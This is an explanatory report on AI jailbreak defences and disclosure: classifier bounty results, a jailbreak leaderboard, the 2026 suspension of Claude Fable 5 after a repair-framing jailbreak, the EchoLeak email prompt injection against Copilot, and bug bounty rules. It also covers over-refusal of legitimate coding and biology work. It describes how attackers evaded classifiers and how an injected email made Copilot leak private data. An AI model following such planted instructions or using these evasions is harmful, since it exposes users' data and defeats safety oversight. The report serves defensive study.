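The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it much too strict for a real product. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a partial jailbreak is much less useful because a novice would need reliable help with nearly every step of a complicated process. That may be true of a chemical weapon, but someone who already knows most of the process might need only one answer.

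Anthropic ran a second contest, open to the public, from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

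The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have repaired them or investigated users who kept setting them off. But Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK government's AI Security Institute also found several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

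### What Anthropic changed after the breaks

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the first design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in a disguised form that made little sense without the question, so the output classifier, which received only the answer, missed it.

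Both weaknesses came from reading the question and the answer separately, so Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads them together. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team added a cheaper first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

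In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in the calculations the model is already making as it writes. It needs hardly any extra computing. In an example based on Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

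*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a break as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
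|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first version still added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, the last would add less than 1%. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, on Cunningham and colleagues' own like-for-like figures. The drop looks larger in their comparison with the first study, which reported a rate of 0.38%. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate must be lower than the refusal rate.

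The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. If the final version had been as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious breaks, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which weakens the comparison. The guarded model and some of the questions and rewards also changed between versions.

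The number of universal jailbreaks followed a similar trend. Testers found four against the first version, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimate, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty ends without a winner, the result may therefore depend as much on who took part as on how strong the safeguards are.

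### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic's studies compare safeguards only on Claude. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, the research group that had tested ChatGPT agent, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. The group broke common jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

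The test set contained 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and continued only with the promising attacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
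|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, but more than three quarters of them were universal against Grok 4.5 and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random attacks, but more often. The tests also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

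FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly overstates the results when it describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested. A jailbreak counted if it worked in just one area, and the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues used an OpenAI model to score the responses and had people check 600 of them. The automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to exceed 75%. They probably weren't, but a model could still have had some fairly dependable jailbreaks and appear in the table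 with a zero.

FAR.AI had already tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and may have helped the two companies fix weaknesses of the kind it later looked for. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the top, may therefore have been better prepared for this test, though that is no reason to doubt the counts.

The leaderboard also can't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training, because FAR.AI sent its attacks through each company's public interface and saw only the complete system's output. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered safeguards. This is an interpretation, though it fits Anthropic's experiments. Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all requests about chemical weapons and explosives, so refusal training or some other safeguard clearly had an effect on each one.

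OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of refusal training from that of the added safeguards. OpenAI tried sophisticated jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol without the other safeguards and found it about as resistant as GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI says that the new model's complete cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional, but together the two statements suggest that most of the recent progress came from outside refusal training. The safeguards also block some honest users, and OpenAI now lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

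### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result from the same model. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch on 9 July 2026, and developed some of them within hours. Callahan (2026) adds in a trade-press article, *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, that the jailbreaks let the model develop working exploits on its own.

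Both results can be true because the two groups attacked in different ways. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent them unchanged, with at most a scripted follow-up. It deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses until it works, because these are expensive to run on hundreds of requests. The institute had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the safeguards, and experts who could change their approach after each failure. FAR.AI also tested only chat responses, while the reported exploits involve a model that works through a task in many steps.

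Timing may also explain some of the difference. The institute tested the safeguards while OpenAI was still working on them, and OpenAI says it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks as testers report them. In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested the released product, which may have included those fixes.

Even without these differences, FAR.AI's result of zero successes would not show that no attack works. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 0.3% of such combinations work. With more than 100 million combinations available, some 300,000 could still work. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less plausible, but they don't prove that none work.

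The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute broke the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of work and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. Davies says his team has jailbroken every frontier model it has tested, though the work has become much harder. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to keep out people who copy methods from the internet. How well they would hold against a skilled team with time and money is much less certain, and the institute's results are the better guide to that.

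### Whether layers multiply

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that an attacker has to get through all of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. For two layers, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, get past both. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 2.5% get past both, which is ten times as many. If the two layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing.

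In the human sample from Anthropic's first study, the input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier let through about one in four of those. These ratios reflect any weaknesses the layers share, but they apply only to the attacks in that sample, so multiplying them does not predict how the system would do against a new technique.

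There are good reasons to expect safeguards to share weaknesses. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples from the same rules, so none would be trained to catch something the rules left out. The error that released 128 extra tokens would have undermined any output classifier, however accurate. FAR.AI had warned about a similar dependence in ChatGPT agent, where many safeguards relied on the same monitoring.

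Cunningham and colleagues tested for this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A second layer seems to help most when it uses a different kind of evidence, in this case the model's internal calculations. However, lower correlation doesn't make the layers independent, and the team chose the weights for the combination on the same attacks it used to measure success, which somewhat overstates the benefit.

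The layers are even less likely to fail independently when an attacker is deliberate. Someone who keeps adjusting an attack until it gets through is looking for cases where every layer fails, and those may be far more common in a long search than in a random sample.

### From blocked attacks to prevented harm

All of these tests count answers, and an answer alone does not injure anyone. Sharma and colleagues tried to relate answers to harm with a simple model of a project that has many steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker likewise had a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step, the chance of getting it for all ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could fill some of the gaps from a textbook,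 a colleague or another AI system.

A successful jailbreak may also give worse help than the score suggests. Cunningham and colleagues took two of the attacks that had beaten the old classifiers and applied them to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A novice might not notice the mistakes. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy much less.

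Anthropic's classifiers also target only weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and their success there does not show whether classifiers would work against fraud or harassment. An exchange classifier reads one conversation at a time, so a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts across several conversations, as in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, may never trigger it.

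A block on one model also doesn't stop the user from trying another. Timm and colleagues expect people who fail with a well-protected system to look for a weaker one. In July 2026, two of the four models FAR.AI tested were both capable and less well protected. A block by Claude Fable 5 may therefore count as a success in Anthropic's figures even if the same person then gets the answer from Grok 4.5 and causes harm.

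## An outside report that took a model offline: Claude Fable 5, 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, when researchers at Amazon reported a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the method worked but disputed how dangerous it was, and there was no agreed way to settle the question. The model had been back in service for only about two weeks when FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks in July and found none.

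### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days so staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

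Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of pre-launch red teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI came fairly close. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step work, but not to a complete long attack. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect partial jailbreaks after the launch, and it had warned that no safeguard was perfect.

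Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the model within days. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

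The two sides give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sources on Anthropic's side said the company received a call without warning at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. American export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

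Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Amazon's report was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls before Fable came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on an approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Claude.

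### What the researchers had shown

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. It declined to look for security problems but produced patches when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. With some manual work, they then turned the results into scripts that tested the patches. Since a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, an attacker might use the same approach to learn where the flaws are.

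Moussouris thought Fable had done what defenders need it to do. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In an open letter, about 100 security professionals called for an end to the controls and argued that several other models could do the same work.

Anthropic tested that argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber claims that Amazon saw the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested. If so, Amazon's own tests are some of the best evidence for Anthropic's position.

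These tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained added little to what attackers already had. They are weaker evidence about the method used to obtain them, because the flaws were minor and already known, and it isn't surprising that less capable models could find them. Anthropic's account doesn't describe a test of the more important question, whether the same approach would have worked on code with flaws that only a model like Mythos can find.

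The administration seems to have worried more about the model behind the safeguards than about the answers Amazon had obtained. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's because it could expose more dangerous capabilities. That worry is reasonable, but it needed to be tested on harder code, and the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence when it issued the order.

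### Criteria for grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a shared way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria, add up the scores and convert the total into a level.

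| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding | Likely score, judging from the published facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The method works on many targets or kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Low to medium |
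| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the method can mount an attack with little effort | A simple request, then some work by hand | Medium to high |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the method | Simple to begin with, and public within days | High |

If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the finding is informational, however easy the method is to find and use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero.

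This rule makes sense, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak if a free tool can do the same job. But the whole grade can then depend on the comparison with other models. If graders thought Amazon's method might also have worked on harder flaws, they could give it a small score for capability gain. How easy the method is to use and discover would then count too, and the finding could be graded well above informational.

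Under Anthropic's draft, graders may raise a jailbreak's severity above the calculated level but may not lower it. One permitted reason is that the developer has no near-term fix. This is in tension with Moussouris's defence of Fable, because she also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. The draft would make that a reason to treat the jailbreak as more serious.

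Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, so a low grade for Amazon's finding isn't independent support for Anthropic's position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome a shared scale but don't want developers to grade jailbreaks without oversight. A developer that boasts of resisting outside testers has a reason to understate their successes. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has seen this from the testers' side. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to do the grading.

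*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Its criteria are similar but also include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before the government chose a response. In June, those tests would have shown fairly quickly whether Fable was unusual.

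### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic's classifiers have to block some of the work that attackers and defenders share and allow the rest. Fable is meant to block ransomware and other plainly criminal work. It is also meant to block exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) because, although professionals do both every day, Anthropic can't yet confirm who is asking. It should allow debugging and repairs to simple flaws. Searching for flaws that other tools can already find falls between these categories, and Fable blocks a large share of such requests as a "safety margin".

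A wider margin catches more harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. It also means that some jailbreaks achieve little, because they only unlock things that Anthropic would have allowed if it could draw the line more precisely. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. It had made Fable's margin much larger than any earlier model's, knowing that this would annoy people. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

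False flags can increase quickly as a classifier's margin widens, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one coding request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If a wider margin raises these figures to 99% and 3%, then in a million requests the classifier stops 40 more harmful ones but flags about 20,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worth it if the 40 could lead to attacks on hospitals, but not if any small model would have answered them anyway.

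The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes each false positive less disruptive. A programmer whose request the classifier wrongly flags still gets a competent answer and a notice explaining the change of model. Anthropic can therefore set a wider safety margin than it could if every flagged request were refused. People who pay for Fable because they need its extra ability still lose that ability on flagged requests, and the difference could be large for a defender working on a difficult flaw.

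### A new classifier in eighteen days

Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It gives no comparable figure for variations on the technique, which a determined attacker would try next.

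CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that includes the old safeguards, as Anthropic's wording implies, the department's own specialists praised protections that its Secretary had judged inadequate. Anthropic gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how hard CAISI tried to get past the new classifier or how often it succeeded.

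The repair sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The new classifier may therefore provide very little protection for the code in Amazon's report. Its value is in keeping people from using the same method to reach abilities that Fable has and Opus 4.8 lacks. By August, Anthropic had made the newer Opus 5 the fallback, so the fallback will need its own checks as those models improve.

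Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. In the days after the relaunch, *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes, users complained that Fable restricted coding tasks more than before and blocked basic biology questions. Moussouris seems to have been partly right about the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic could block the method, but doing so inconvenienced some people who were doing the work she wanted to protect.

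Anthropic would have faced the same choice if it had relied on refusal training alone. Fable had already declined the request that mentioned security and accepted the one that looked like maintenance. Training it to refuse both would have denied a basic service to every programmer, including those repairing their own code. With a separate classifier, Anthropic at least didn't have to retrain Fable itself.

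### The terms of the return

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited a little longer.

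Lutnick based his decision partly on commitments from Anthropic. Cyber Security News (2026) lists commitments to find and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

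In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promises to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It also promised computing power for government research and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

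Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic had given the government access to Fable's safeguards before the launch. The most useful addition may be the promise to share new safeguards for independent testing after a jailbreak, because it makes retesting part of the process. It remains unclear how much any single promise mattered. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that officials did not immediately explain which changes or assurances had persuaded them.

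### Was the response proportionate?

On a favourable reading, the system worked. An outside team found a gap and told Anthropic, which closed it in less than three weeks, and a government institute tested the result. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated". The pressure also led to a grading scale and a new reporting channel, which Anthropic could have set up before the launch.

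Anthropic objected that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process with clear and fair rules. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing for two weeks, although nobody had reported a problem with their use of it.

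The evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's findings were. The government had a better case for demanding a quick investigation, since Anthropic was asking it to trust safeguards around a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. But the government issued its order before anyone had established how serious the problem was, and the testing that could have informed that decision took place over the following two weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told a congressional committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

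The effect on future reports is harder to judge. Researchers usually report a flaw privately because they expect the developer to fix it. If the developer can lose its main product because of a report, a company with a stake in that developer may prefer to say nothing. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched". A competitor might be tempted to take even a minor finding straight to the government.

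These are still predictions, and Anthropic has made reporting easier. Its new programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains this openness, because Anthropic still requires strict confidentiality from people who report jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. If they are right, the suspension improved reporting only for cyber jailbreaks.

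## Flaws reported by outsiders: EchoLeak and the bug bounty programmes

In January 2025, Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that it had found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and published its findings on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Aim was following coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had time to fix it.

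### An email that nobody had to open

EchoLeak was a prompt injection. The attacker sent the victim an innocent-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. If the victim later asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned, such as the company's rules on leave, Copilot would find the email while looking for an answer, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker's server. The information at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

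Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft scored it higher because it assumed an attack could also affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, while the database counted only the theft of information. Microsoft said no customers had suffered from the flaw, and three days after Aim's announcement the American cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of anyone exploiting it.

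The repair took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw, and that one reason was that Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Aim had good reason to wait before publishing, because attackers could have looked for whatever the first fix had missed.

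Refusal training could not have solved this problem, because the user asked for nothing harmful, and an assistant that refused ordinary requests, such as explaining a company's leave policy, would be useless. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, but OpenAI's results with ChatGPT agent show that this was still unreliable in 2025. EchoLeak also bypassed Copilot's classifier for detecting prompt injections and its controls meant to stop data from leaving through links and images.

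Gruss blames the design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Willison (2025) makes a similar diagnosis in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*. He had seen related attacks in a dozen products, and thinks data theft becomes possible whenever a system can read private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send data out. On this view, a developer should remove at least one of the three. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything outside the company could still be fooled, but would have much less opportunity to leak data. But people buy office assistants largely because they combine these abilities.

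Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak didn't rule out similar attacks. According to The Next Web, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. This chain of three flaws in Copilot's search function could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. The attack needed one click from the victim.

### What counts as a payable flaw

Bug bounties were first developed for conventional software, where a flaw usually has a definite cause and repair. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded safety problems with its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report them on a separate form, but for no reward.

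OpenAI partly changed its position in March 2026, when it opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some flaws that involve no conventional security vulnerability. It runs a separate biology programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| OpenAI programme | What qualifies | Who can take part | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Conventional flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Independent researchers | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
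| Safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, ways around bans, leaks of company secrets | Independent researchers | $7,500 at the launch in March 2026 |
| Biology | A universal jailbreak that gets past a fixed set of biosafety questions | Vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

The rule that a hijacking must work at least half the time excludes some dangerous attacks. Suppose that an injection works on one try in five, and that an attacker sends it to ten employees of the same company. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

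1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case under this rule.

However, a high threshold makes it much easier to check a repair. If an attack used to work half the time, it would fail ten times in a row without a repair only about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). If it used to work only 5% of the time, that would happen about 60% of the time, so OpenAI's staff would need far more tries to confirm that they had fixed it. The threshold probably saves a lot of work, but a low success rate doesn't mean that an attack is harmless.

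Paying for reports of ways around account bans is a good use of a bounty, since a ban does little if the user can keep returning on new accounts. Outsiders can test bans from the same position as a real abuser, and engineers can often fix gaps in account checks.

OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. These exclusions are easy to defend. It is harder to decide what to do about jailbreaks for fraud or harassment, which may do damage but don't belong in the biology programme. OpenAI says it may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. A researcher who finds a general weakness with no obvious repair has little assurance of being paid, although such a weakness may be the most useful for the company to know about.

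### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI has raised its rewards for reporting security flaws much faster than it has opened its safety programme to new kinds of report. According to its *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added bonuses and raised the ordinary rewards, and that the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, while the $100,000 maximum is for exceptional flaws.

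The figure of $172,000 is an example of what a researcher could earn, and OpenAI had not paid anyone that amount, Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes. It comes from multiplying the top reward by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The remaining bonus, for a researcher's record with the programme, must then also be about 1.15:

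$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

The rise seems to have been overdue, since Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI had paid researchers at Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that allows a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account goes from $6,500 to $51,577.

The security programme still offers much larger rewards than the safety programme. A researcher could earn $100,000 before bonuses for a conventional flaw that exposes users' messages. Quinn puts the maximum for safety flaws at $7,500, including injections that make an agent reveal the same kind of information. A lower reward may be justified if an injection is easier to find or reaches only one victim at a time, but EchoLeak was also an injection, and Microsoft classed it as critical. OpenAI's two teams can pass reports to each other,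 so a serious injection might still qualify for the higher reward.

Unlike the Safety Bug Bounty, the biology programme is private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set out the first version in April. Vetted biology red-teamers had to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial successes. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

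On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, still by application and under a non-disclosure agreement. It did not say whether anyone had won the first prize. Perhaps nobody had and OpenAI wanted testers to try harder, or perhaps several people had come close. These possibilities imply very different things about how safe GPT-5.5 was, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

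### Google and Anthropic draw other lines

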